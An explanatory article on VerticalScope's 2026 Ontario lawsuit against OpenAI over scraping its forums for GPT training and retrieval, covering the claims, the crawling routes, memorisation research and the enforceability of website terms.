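# VerticalScope v. OpenAI: the Canadian lawsuit over scraping online forums to train GPT models

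## The claim, the parties and the court

*VerticalScope v. OpenAI* is a Canadian lawsuit about copying online forums and review sites to build and run AI language models. VerticalScope, a Toronto company with more than 1,200 hobby and consumer websites, accuses OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, of copying their contents without permission or payment. It alleges that OpenAI trained its GPT models (the language models that write ChatGPT's answers) on text from the sites and still collects pages from them when people ask ChatGPT questions. It says the copying began as early as 2015. Much of the dispute concerns scraping, which is the automated copying of website content, and crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI did what VerticalScope alleges or whether that would break the law.

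VerticalScope's *Statement of Claim* (2026) is dated 25 May 2026, and the Ontario Superior Court of Justice issued it in Toronto the next day under file number CL-26-00000243-0000. In Ontario, a lawsuit of this kind starts with a statement of claim, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations and the orders it wants. The allegations are not evidence, and the plaintiff still has to prove them.

The letters CL stand for the Commercial List, which is part of the Superior Court in Toronto. *Toronto's Commercial List* (2013), a short guide from the law firm Lerners, says the list dates from 1991 and has its own team of judges experienced in managing complex commercial litigation. It typically hears bankruptcies, corporate restructurings and company-law disputes, though a party can ask for the court's permission to move another kind of case onto it. Under a practice direction from the Ontario Superior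 Court of Justice (2023), plaintiffs can bring most eligible matters on either the Commercial List or the general civil list. A group of Canadian news publishers had already sued OpenAI on the Commercial List, using the same law firm as VerticalScope, Lenczner Slaght.

### The plaintiffs and their websites

The plaintiffs are VerticalScope Inc. and its wholly owned subsidiary, Second Media Corp. Their lawyers use "VerticalScope" for both companies together. VerticalScope Inc. was founded in 1999 and has its headquarters in Toronto, and its parent company trades on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Second Media runs some of the sites. An appendix to the claim lists 50 websites under Second Media's name, nearly all of them firearms forums such as coltforum.com and glock.pro. The list for VerticalScope Inc. is much longer and also includes one of those 50, utahconcealedcarry.com.

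The best-known site is RedFlagDeals.com, where Canadians share bargains. AutoGuide.com publishes car news and reviews. Many of the other sites are for owners of a particular make or model of car, truck or motorcycle, but some cover beekeeping, knitting, classical music and recovery from hysterectomy. VerticalScope makes its money mainly by showing ads to visitors, who tend to come when they are thinking of buying something.

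VerticalScope pleads the following scale:

- more than 2.3 billion posts by forum users
- more than 130 billion words and more than 130 million images in those posts
- 70 million registered users
- 90 million monthly active users

These are the company's own figures, and no court has tested them. They imply an average of about 57 words per post, which is plausible for a forum. If the two user counts measure the same thing, at least 20 million people a month use the sites without an account. This matters to the contract claim because VerticalScope argues that visitors accept its conditions by registering or just by using a site.

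### Owned Works and Licensed Works

VerticalScope divides its content into two categories, which determine the scope of each part of the lawsuit. The Owned Works are articles, reviews and guides that paid writers and editors produce and in which VerticalScope says it holds the copyright. The Licensed Works are posts and images that forum users contribute and license to VerticalScope. "Works" alone refers to both categories.

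All of the 2.3 billion posts are Licensed Works. VerticalScope gives no comparable number for the Owned Works, and a footnote says only that it will provide further particulars of the Works later, given their volume. But it asks the court to declare that OpenAI infringed copyright only in the Owned Works. So the largest figures in the case describe material outside the main copyright claim, and VerticalScope has to rely on other kinds of law to protect that material.

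| Head of claim | What VerticalScope alleges | Works covered | Declaration sought? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | OpenAI broke the Terms of Use, the conditions published on the sites | Owned and Licensed | Yes |
| Interference with contracts | OpenAI hired outside crawling services and so caused them to break the same terms | Owned and Licensed | No |
| Copyright infringement | OpenAI copied and communicated the works, or authorised or induced others to infringe | Owned only | Yes |
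| Circumvention | OpenAI got round technological protection measures, meaning technology that controls access to works or restricts copying | Owned and Licensed | Yes |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI gained at VerticalScope's expense with no legal reason for the gain | Owned and Licensed | Yes |

The "No" in the table reflects an oddity in the drafting. VerticalScope devotes nine paragraphs to interference with contracts and says it suffered damage as a result, but it leaves interference out of both the declarations it seeks at the start of the claim and the specific requests for money that follow. It is unclear whether the omission was deliberate. As the claim stands, a judge who found that OpenAI had interfered with those contracts would have no specific request to grant on that ground. The practical effect may be small, since VerticalScope also asks for any further relief the court thinks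 just, and plaintiffs can often amend a claim.

Besides declarations, VerticalScope seeks damages or a share of OpenAI's profits, punitive damages, and permanent injunctions against further copying. It does not give a total for the money it seeks, and it leaves most of the amounts to be decided at trial.

### The six OpenAI defendants

VerticalScope has sued six companies in the OpenAI group, all Delaware entities with head offices in California. It alleges that they played different roles in the conduct at issue.

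OpenAI OpCo, LLC is the central defendant. VerticalScope says OpCo runs the web crawler and owns most of the intellectual property in the GPT models, along with the code for crawling, training and search. OpCo also holds OpenAI's Canadian trademarks. Its subsidiary OAI International, Inc. advertises, licenses OpenAI's tools and contracts with users, including users in Ontario. It also buys goods and services for the group.

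OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the parent of the rest. VerticalScope says it ran the core business from 2015 until 2019, when it transferred its assets to OpCo, and that it no longer operates actively. VerticalScope needs it as a defendant because the alleged copying goes back to those early years. The remaining three, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global, LLC, own OpCo directly or indirectly. VerticalScope accuses them of profiting from what the operating companies did, not of running crawlers.

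VerticalScope wants all six defendants held jointly and severally liable, which would let it collect an entire award from any one of them. To support this, it argues that they formed a common enterprise under agreements it has not seen. It concedes that only OpenAI knows the full details of each company's role. Plaintiffs often lack such details before the two sides exchange documents. The division of labour described above is therefore VerticalScope's reconstruction, and OpenAI may dispute parts of it.

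Microsoft is not a defendant, although VerticalScope describes it as a partner that sells OpenAI's services in Canada and hosts them on servers in Toronto.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's only known response to this lawsuit is a spokesperson's comment to the legal newspaper Law Times, quoted in *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*. The spokesperson said the company's models are "trained on publicly available data and grounded in the principles of fair use". In the quoted words, the spokesperson neither admitted nor denied copying VerticalScope's sites, and did not mention the Terms of Use. "Fair use" is the name of an American exception to copyright. The Canadian exception is fair dealing, which covers only purposes listed in the Copyright Act. The comment does not commit OpenAI to a particular defence, and its lawyers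 may well argue something different in an Ontario court.

By early December 2026, no statement of defence, motion or timetable in the case had become public. Under the notice on the cover of the claim, a defendant served in the United States has forty days to file a defence, plus ten more if it first files a notice that it intends to defend. If VerticalScope had served the claim on the day the court issued it, that time would have run out in mid-July, but the date of service is not public and parties often agree to extensions. A plaintiff can seek default judgment against a defendant who does not respond, but there is no sign that VerticalScope has done so.

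OpenAI may also have filed something that no newspaper reported. Or both sides may have been waiting for the news publishers' case, where OpenAI had argued that the dispute belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on that point on 13 November 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). This explanation is a guess, though the timing fits. The only firm deadline publicly known is May 2031, when the action lapses automatically after five years unless someone has already set it down for trial or ended it, or the court orders otherwise.

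### The second such case, or the third?

Law Times described the lawsuit as only the second known copyright claim against OpenAI in Canada that is not a class action. In a class action, one person or company sues on behalf of a group with similar complaints, and a court must first approve the case as a class action, a step called certification. VerticalScope is suing only for itself, so it doesn't need certification. Sana Halwani, one of its lawyers at Lenczner Slaght, told the newspaper that ordinary actions tend to move much faster for that reason.

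The count of two comes from Halwani, who qualified it with "to her knowledge". Her firm's announcement (Lenczner Slaght, 2026) also called the lawsuit the second of its kind in Canada, after the news publishers' claim, and likened it to Reddit's American suits against Anthropic and Perplexity. *Scraping, Copyright, and AI Development*, by the law firm BD&P, later repeated the number without qualification.

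The lawyers' claim seems to be wrong. Six months earlier, on 24 November 2025, the Montréal news outlet La Presse (2025) announced that it had sued OpenAI in its own name in Québec Superior Court over the use of thousands of its articles in training. Unless the lawyers meant "of its kind" in some narrower sense, VerticalScope's case is at least the third. No later case of this kind against OpenAI had come to light by early December 2026.

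VerticalScope may have to answer an argument that it sued too late. Patrick Bourbeau, La Presse's head of legal affairs, told the news site Isarta that the time limit for suing is three years in Québec and two in Ontario, and that in timing its own suit La Presse had counted from ChatGPT's public launch on 30 November 2022. VerticalScope sued in Ontario almost three and a half years after that launch. Its claim may still be in time, because time limits usually depend on when a plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong, and VerticalScope alleges that the scraping continues today. But OpenAI has an obvious reason to raise the time limit, at least against the oldest allegations, which go back to 2015.

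### Other Canadian suits over AI and copyright

Scraping disputes reached Canadian courts before generative AI cases did. Business Law Today's *Scraping the Surface* cites a 2019 Federal Court ruling against a website that had scraped Toronto real estate listings. The AI cases began on 4 November 2024, when the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a non-profit legal database, sued the businesses behind Caseway, an AI research assistant for lawyers, in British Columbia. CanLII alleges that Caseway downloaded its collection in bulk and then offered the content to paying subscribers, according to Lexpert's *Terms of service and negligence claims, third-party liability*. The news publishers' suit against OpenAI followed within weeks. Lexpert's *Court rulings on alleged copyright infringement by AI pit creators* notes that a British Columbia artist proposed a class action against OpenAI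 and Microsoft at about the same time, over copyrighted works used in training.

Class actions over AI then multiplied. Canadian courts receive around 200 new class actions of all kinds each year, the Montréal lawyer Merminod estimates in *The rise of AI class actions in Canada*, and most are filed in Québec and British Columbia. The AI cases have followed that pattern. Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* counted at least six proposed in 2025 against developers of language models, in the Federal Court and the courts of those two provinces. At least one, in Québec, was on hold. The writer J.B. MacKinnon alone filed four in British Columbia, against Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic and Databricks. MacKinnon alleges that Nvidia used a dataset of 196,640 books that included his own, according to Publishers Weekly's *Canadian author sues four AI companies for copyright infringement*.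 Apple, Google and Stability AI have also faced proposed class actions. Lenczner Slaght's *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* reported in February 2026 that courts had certified none of the 2025 cases.

The suits that followed VerticalScope's have targeted other AI companies. Mach (2026), in *Canadian music rights org sues AI music generator Suno for copyright infringement*, reported in September that Suno was facing a Canadian claim after similar ones in the United States and Europe. On 6 October 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press, all plaintiffs in the 2024 case against OpenAI, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in Ontario. They accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright, breaching their websites' terms and circumventing technological protection measures, according to CP24's *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic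 in Ontario* (2026). Their claim resembles VerticalScope's, even in its wording. VerticalScope writes that OpenAI "capitalized on the commercial success of its GPT models", and the publishers write that Anthropic "capitalized on the commercial success of its AI models", so the drafters probably worked from a common text.

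## How forum posts could reach OpenAI's models and answers

A forum post can reach a ChatGPT answer in two ways. OpenAI may have put the post into a model's training data, the text the model learns from before its release. Or ChatGPT may look the post up when someone asks a question (retrieval). VerticalScope alleges both, and it alleges three routes into the training data: OpenAI's own crawlers, crawlers that did not identify themselves as OpenAI's, and a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl.

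Suppose a member of RedFlagDeals starts a thread about a sale on winter tires, forty people reply with prices from other stores, and readers vote the thread up. Anyone can read the thread without an account. As a forum thread, it is a Licensed Work and falls outside the main copyright claim.

### From a web page to a trained model

All three training routes lead into the same process. A crawler requests a page by its address and saves it. VerticalScope says scrapers record these addresses to avoid collecting the same page twice. The developer then extracts the text, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or parts of words turned into numbers. In pre-training, the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to improve the predictions. The tire thread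 would be one of a vast number of documents that each shift the weights slightly.

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how OpenAI did this. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote it with its counterparts in Québec, British Columbia and Alberta, and they published it less than three weeks before VerticalScope sued. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. Publicly accessible web pages made up more than 99% of the trillions of words of pre-training data. OpenAI said it removed only a few categories of website, and the regulators inferred that text from discussion forums "would likely be included".

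The regulators' summary, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), drops the word "likely" and lists forums as a source. The longer document's wording is safer, because OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems and they relied heavily on its written answers and interviews with its staff. Still, OpenAI told them that its models need informal, real-world exchanges to learn how people use language with each other. Forums are full of such exchanges, which supports the regulators' inference. But none of this shows that OpenAI took anything from RedFlagDeals in particular.

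OpenAI stored the web data "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. A thread collected for one model could therefore help train several. VerticalScope alleges that copies of its posts are in both the datasets and the models. OpenAI told the regulators that its models do not store copies of their training data. Whether a trained model is legally a copy is a separate question. That question is simpler for the datasets, because software can turn their tokens back into readable text.

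A trained model answers a question about tires by generating one token at a time from its weights. The wording is usually new but sometimes closely matches a training document, so researchers have tried to measure how much text models memorise.

### OpenAI's own crawlers

Besides a bot that checks ads, OpenAI documents three automated visitors. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training data, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User visits a page in response to a user's request. Site owners can accept some and refuse others in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they should not visit. If a site accepts both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes, so a server log showing only a search visit to the tire thread would not rule out training. VerticalScope says it regularly updates its robots.txt restrictions,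 but it does not say which OpenAI crawlers it listed there, or when.

OpenAI collected most of the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before it introduced GPTBot on 7 August 2023, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Until then, OpenAI relied on outside archives and undisclosed collection, and it had not published a way for websites to opt out. VerticalScope's server logs from those years might not contain OpenAI's name even if OpenAI had visited its sites every day.

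Server logs could be much better evidence for later models. Any scraper can call itself GPTBot, but OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the real GPTBot uses (21 ranges in August 2026), so a site owner can check visitors against the list. PPC Land cites an analysis of more than seven billion server log entries, in which Botify and Nectiv found that OpenAI's automated crawling tripled after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Some of that traffic may well have gone to VerticalScope's sites, but VerticalScope pleads no dates, addresses or numbers of visits.

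Blocking GPTBot now would not undo earlier copying. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it cannot feasibly "untrain" a model to forget particular information. It can only filter the material out of future training and block it from appearing in answers. Search Engine World reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI promised to support a common opt-out signal for several AI developers. The signal would also leave existing models unchanged.

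### Crawlers under other names

VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI also used undeclared crawlers at internet addresses not publicly linked to it, including outside crawling services that it directed. If one of these crawlers copied the tire thread, it would look like an ordinary browser or an unrelated company. If an outside service ran the crawler, the service would save the page and pass it to OpenAI, which could add it to a training dataset or use it to answer a question.

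This is the hardest of the alleged routes to check because VerticalScope names no crawling service and gives no example of an address or a visit. OpenAI says in its guidance for advertisers that its own crawlers respect robots.txt and stop immediately if the file disallows access, but that does not settle what contractors might do. The nearest public evidence is industry-wide. TollBit, which monitors AI crawlers, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe were reaching pages that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land, but the figure does not show whether OpenAI's were among them.

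A website's logs can show that a suspicious visitor copied thousands of pages in an hour, but not normally who paid for the copying. To connect the visitor to OpenAI, VerticalScope would need other evidence, such as a contract or invoice from a crawling service. It could also show a made-up phrase only to that visitor, then check whether ChatGPT repeats it. VerticalScope's claim does not include any evidence of this kind.

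### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. Its crawler, CCBot, could have saved the tire thread years before OpenAI downloaded the archive. OpenAI would then have a copy without visiting RedFlagDeals, and the site's logs would list only CCBot. A website that refuses GPTBot may still allow CCBot.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix. OpenAI also named the archive as a source in its answers to the Canadian regulators. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* listed Common Crawl text among the training data. The company did the same for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

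None of those disclosures shows that the tire thread was used to train any of these models. Common Crawl takes repeated snapshots of the web, and each may include some of a forum's threads and miss others. A developer then chooses which snapshots to use and filters them. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from snapshots made between 2016 and 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes, or just over 1%. It favoured pages that resembled text it already considered good, and it removed near-duplicates. This filtering could easily have removed a page of short replies about tire prices. OpenAI has not said which snapshots or pages it used for its recent models.

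Even if CCBot never reached RedFlagDeals, a reply posted there could have entered the training data, because people quote and repost forum comments on other sites. OpenAI made a similar point in a 2024 paper on opt-outs, which called robots.txt an incomplete solution because creators often do not control the websites where their work appears.

Anyone can search Common Crawl's public index by web address, so VerticalScope could have counted its own pages in each snapshot without OpenAI's help. The body of its claim gives no such count. VerticalScope's forums are so large that some of their text very likely passed OpenAI's filters, but it is unclear which posts were used to train each model, or how many.

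### Retrieval when a user asks a question

If someone asks ChatGPT where to find cheap winter tires this week, the system may search an index of pages that OAI-SearchBot has found, or ChatGPT-User may visit a forum thread directly. Software then adds text from the thread to the question, and the model processes both before writing an answer. The answer might quote a reply, summarise the discussion or just link to it. VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI keeps copies of the pages it retrieves, along with records of users' questions and ChatGPT's answers.

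VerticalScope describes retrieval as a way to "augment" OpenAI's models, which could be misleading because reading a page to answer one question does not change a model's weights. However, OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it used some conversations, including ChatGPT's answers, to refine GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unless users opted out, so an answer that quoted the tire thread could in principle become training text later.

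Threads from a site that blocks GPTBot may still appear in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the request. PPC Land reports that OpenAI adopted this position on 9 December 2025, when it removed language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt. This part of VerticalScope's account of retrieval matches OpenAI's documentation, because OpenAI fetches pages on demand and does not promise that robots.txt will stop it.

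Retrieval should also be easier to prove than training. VerticalScope could ask ChatGPT about a new thread, save the answer, and look for a visit from one of ChatGPT-User's published addresses at that moment. A model trained before the thread existed could not have learned about it in training. VerticalScope alleges that ChatGPT draws visitors away from its sites by repeating its content word for word or nearly so, summarizing it, or paraphrasing it, but VerticalScope gives no example of such an answer.

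### Did the copying begin in 2015?

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so VerticalScope's start date of "as early as 2015" covers at most a few weeks of that year, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI was collecting forum pages then. It released its first GPT model in June 2018, trained on a collection of books.

GPT-2, released in 2019, was the first GPT model known to have learned from a large collection of web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on WebText, a dataset of millions of pages. SourcePulse's *openwebtext*, which describes an attempt to recreate the dataset, explains that WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of users' votes. A RedFlagDeals thread could have been included only if such a post linked to it.

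OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says the company began collecting data "in approximately 2018" and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. The 2018 date fits GPT-2 reasonably well. The 2021 date can't apply to all of OpenAI's work, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out earlier. It may refer only to the newer systems that the California law covers.

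The age of a page is a different matter from the date when OpenAI copied it. Common Crawl could have saved a thread in 2015 and supplied it to OpenAI several years later. VerticalScope may have chosen 2015 simply because OpenAI was founded then, and it says that only OpenAI knows the precise timing. On the public evidence, 2018 is a much better estimate of when large-scale collection began. (VerticalScope also lists "ChatGPT-1", "ChatGPT-2" and "ChatGPT-3" among the early models. Those were GPT models that came out before ChatGPT.)

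### Are forum rankings useful for training?

VerticalScope argues that its forums are "uniquely valuable" to AI developers because members correct, endorse and rank one another's contributions. Its lawyer Sana Halwani told Law Times that this vetting makes the posts especially useful for training. In the claim, VerticalScope links the rankings to a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

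RLHF comes after pre-training, when a model can write fluently but does not reliably give helpful answers. It usually works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers from best to worst.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

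OpenAI employees and contractors rank answers by quality, safety and relevance, and also write example answers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The regulators list users' conversations with ChatGPT and text from these trainers, but not forum votes, as the sources of the data used to refine GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after pre-training.

Other developers have used forum votes in this way, so VerticalScope's idea is technically sound. In 2021 Anthropic researchers trained preference models, which serve as reward models, first on data from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then on rankings made for the purpose. Stanford researchers later released a dataset of 385,000 preferences drawn from Reddit, each comparing two replies to the same post. Raw votes need careful handling because early replies collect more votes just from being seen by more people.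 The Stanford researchers therefore counted a reply as preferred only if it had a higher score despite arriving later.

The comparison to RLHF also suits some of VerticalScope's forums better than others. When several people answer a question about a noisy gearbox and members endorse one reply, the result looks a lot like an RLHF ranking. Votes on the tire thread probably measure how good the sale was, which has little to do with how well anyone wrote. VerticalScope says only that its content "supports" RLHF. It does not directly allege that OpenAI trained a reward model on its votes, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI did.

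A developer can also use votes in a simpler way, to pick out good text for pre-training. OpenAI did this with Reddit votes when it built WebText. VerticalScope's argument about human vetting would be stronger if it relied on this use, because it would not need a theory about RLHF.

### How much text do models reproduce?

If ChatGPT could reproduce the tire thread without looking it up, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had trained on it. Recent studies show that models can reproduce long passages from some books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave Meta's Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had it continue, feeding its output back in as it went. The model reproduced the whole book with very high similarity. They also recovered large parts of several other books piece by piece, but did not succeed with every book. More popular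 books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests of models whose weights anyone can download, using short passages from throughout each book. For some books, Llama 3 models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers had expected in the worst case. They then showed that a model could rebuild a heavily memorised book from a single opening passage.

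Commercial products are harder to test because outsiders can't see their weights and companies change them without notice. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them, usually by giving each model the opening of a book and running the procedure once. The researchers extracted two whole copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most experiments, a model reproduced at least part of the first chapter but often then departed from the real text. The researchers warn against using the results to rank companies' models, so the Claude result is weak evidence of how much text OpenAI's models would reproduce.

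The results also don't transfer easily to forums. A famous novel appears on the web in many copies, while the tire thread may exist in only one place, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it removes duplicate content. A model is therefore less likely to have memorised the thread. If ChatGPT quoted it accurately, it probably retrieved the thread from the web, unless the tester had turned web access off.

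A failed test would not clear OpenAI either. The 2026 study describes its results as a loose lower bound, so a model may have memorised more than the study extracted. Developers also train models not to recite their sources, which can hide memorised text without removing it. Ma and colleagues undid such protections in a Llama 3.1 model with further training that changed only a tiny fraction of its weights.

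### Proving what OpenAI copied

An objection to the news publishers' earlier lawsuit against OpenAI also applies here. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published *The AI Copyright Conundrum*, which gives its author's opinion and not necessarily the clinic's. The piece argues that the publishers pleaded very few concrete facts. They did not identify particular articles that OpenAI had copied, give examples of ChatGPT reproducing them, or explain how they knew that OpenAI had got past their technical barriers. They inferred that OpenAI had probably trained on their articles because the articles were online and OpenAI trained on huge amounts of online text. The piece argues that this amounts to asking OpenAI to prove a negative.

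The publishers respond that only OpenAI has the facts. The author accepts much of this. A plaintiff does not have to set out every detail at the start, especially those the defendant controls, and the author thinks the publishers probably pleaded enough to go ahead. The risk comes later, if the documents OpenAI must hand over do not contain the missing facts.

The objection about proving a negative seems overstated. OpenAI has kept its training datasets, and it told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can check, on request, whether people's names appear in them. If it can search for a name, it can presumably search for "redflagdeals.com" or a distinctive sentence from a thread. A search might miss text that OpenAI had altered or collected from another site, but it would be a reasonable place to start.

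European disclosure rules may also help. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the official template for training data summaries requires AI companies to list the top 10% of the domain names from which they took online data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries also name the crawlers and give the periods of collection. A large site like RedFlagDeals might appear in such a list, though its absence would prove little because 90% of domains can be left out. But AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the 39 summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

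VerticalScope's claim is more specific than the publishers' about how the copying might have happened, but hardly more so about what OpenAI copied, and it identifies no copied thread. In a passage quoted by MediaPost, the publishers alleged that OpenAI obtained much of its training data by scraping. VerticalScope uses almost the same sentence but adds "and/or their Third-Party Crawlers". It also alleges the use of unlisted internet addresses and describes the defences on its sites, including limits on how many pages a visitor can request in ten or sixty seconds.

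OpenAI holds some of the missing facts, such as the contents of its datasets and any contracts with crawling services. VerticalScope can gather others itself by searching its server logs, counting its pages in Common Crawl and saving ChatGPT's answers about new threads. It may have done all of this already and be holding the results back for later in the case, as plaintiffs are usually free to do.

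## Whether website terms bind a crawler

Even if VerticalScope proves that OpenAI copied its forums, it must also show that the copying was unlawful. Its most important argument about the forum posts, which the copyright infringement claim doesn't cover, is breach of contract. VerticalScope can sue a visitor for breaking a promise about how the posts would be used, even if it doesn't own them.

A contract can also restrict activities that copyright law allows. Copyright does not protect facts, such as a store's price for a winter tire, but a visitor to a website can promise not to collect them for business. Fair dealing is also not an obvious defence to a claim for breach of contract.

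A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Most of VerticalScope's pages are open to anyone, so a crawler can read them without clicking "I agree". VerticalScope therefore relies largely on browsewrap, terms that visitors supposedly accept by using the site. It has to persuade the court that OpenAI accepted the terms this way and that they prohibited what OpenAI did.

### Six versions of the Terms of Use

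VerticalScope quotes extracts from six versions of its terms in Appendix B of the claim. The core provisions hardly change between 2015 and 2026. In every version, a visitor who accesses the site is "agreeing to be bound", and anyone who disagrees should not use it. Visitors may view, print or download free content for non-commercial, personal or educational purposes, but may not make "any commercial use" of it. A separate clause forbids copying material from the site "in any way". Ontario law governs the agreement, and users "irrevocably attorn" to the Ontario courts, meaning they accept those courts' authority.

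The changes that matter to a crawler came late:

| Version | What is new for crawling and AI |
| --- | --- |
| 23 February 2015 | General limits on copying and commercial use. Nothing on scraping, crawlers or AI |
| 13 November 2020 | Nothing, though the clauses are in a different order |
| 6 May 2022 | Nothing on scraping, crawlers or AI. The indemnity now covers breaches of any of the terms |
| 4 July 2024 | First mention of scraping, and a ban on overburdening servers |
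| 5 July 2025 | Nothing. The 2024 wording on scraping and servers stays |
| 4 May 2026 | First ban on training AI, along with bans on automated collection and on ignoring robots.txt, unless VerticalScope agrees in writing |

VerticalScope first mentioned AI training in its website terms 22 days before the court issued the company's claim, so nearly all of the copying it complains about must have happened under earlier versions. OpenAI could ask why VerticalScope added the ban if the old terms already covered training. That argument would be fair but not decisive, since companies often rewrite their terms to clarify what they think they already prohibit.

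VerticalScope's 2024 wording adds "Scrape the Web Site or" to the start of an old rule against gathering other users' email addresses and personal information for marketing. OpenAI could argue that the whole rule is still about personal information. The grammar favours VerticalScope, because "scrape" has its own object, "the Web Site", and makes sense without the rest of the sentence. But this rule is an odd place for a general ban on scraping, and courts can read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it.

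For anything before July 2024, VerticalScope has to rely on the general limits in its terms. Using the tire thread to train a model that OpenAI sells looks like commercial use in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's early work is less clear, because it was a non-profit until it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and could describe some of its first collecting as non-commercial research. VerticalScope could respond that the clause against copying "in any way" makes no exception for research. But that clause can't be read quite literally, because a browser copies every page it displays and the same terms let visitors download content. A judge would have to read the two clauses together, and it is hard to predict how much copying by a non-profit laboratory they would allow.

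VerticalScope also says the terms have covered its sites "at all relevant times since 2015", but it puts its standard terms on a site when it launches or acquires the site. If it bought a forum in 2020, it could hardly rely on those terms for visits in 2017. The claim does not include acquisition dates.

### Where the pleading goes further than the clauses

VerticalScope's summary of its terms is sometimes stricter than the actual terms. The company says its content may be used only for "personal, non-commercial use", but the terms also permit use for educational purposes. The difference probably doesn't help OpenAI much, since most people do not consider training a language model to be education.

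A bigger mismatch concerns competition. VerticalScope pleads that nobody may use the Works to urge people to "cease using the website" or visit a competing one. Such a rule would help its case against ChatGPT, which it accuses of drawing readers away. In the appendix, however, those words come from a rule about advertising and soliciting on the site, which also covers buying, selling and asking for donations. That rule restricts use of the "Web Site", not the Works. A member who posted "leave RedFlagDeals and join my forum" would break it, but it is much harder to see how ChatGPT would break it by answering a question about tires on OpenAI's own service.

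VerticalScope also wants OpenAI to cover its costs, including legal fees, under an indemnity clause. In the quoted clause, visitors promise to protect VerticalScope against "third party claims, demands, liabilities, costs, or expenses". The more natural reading is that this covers lawsuits by outsiders against VerticalScope over something a visitor did. No outsider is making a claim here. VerticalScope could argue that "third party" describes only the claims and that the costs can be its own. It omits the words "third party" from its summary of the clause.

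The indemnity had a smaller gap between November 2020 and May 2022. It then covered breaches of "the foregoing provisions", but in the appendix the clauses on copying and the limited licence come after it. The 2022 version fixed this by extending the indemnity to the other provisions of the terms.

Finally, VerticalScope accuses OpenAI of using "robots, spiders" and similar tools without written consent, and of using the content in a way that harms VerticalScope's interests. None of the six extracts contains a rule in those words. The May 2026 version covers automated tools, but the earlier ones do not mention them. The wording of the accusation may come from another website's terms or from an earlier lawsuit. The appendix contains only extracts, so the full terms might include something closer, although it would be strange to leave out the most helpful clause.

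### Can a crawler agree to a contract?

A contract normally needs an offer, acceptance, and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something. The person accepting must also have had notice of the terms. Suppose OpenAI's GPTBot visited the tire thread in August 2024, a month after VerticalScope first mentioned scraping. The site's terms would be the offer.

VerticalScope pleads that OpenAI had "actual or constructive notice" of its website terms, meaning that OpenAI knew about them or should have known. It does not say who at OpenAI read the terms, when they did so, or how prominently VerticalScope's pages displayed the link to them, and it does not mention sending OpenAI a warning letter. GPTBot might have saved a copy of the terms along with a forum thread, but that would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew their contents.

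OpenAI could also point to robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers a site's instructions. If RedFlagDeals had allowed GPTBot in that file while prohibiting scraping in its terms of use, OpenAI could argue that it had followed the instructions meant for its software. If robots.txt had disallowed GPTBot, the file would help VerticalScope by showing that OpenAI had a clear signal to stay out. That would not prove OpenAI knew the rest of the terms, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance.

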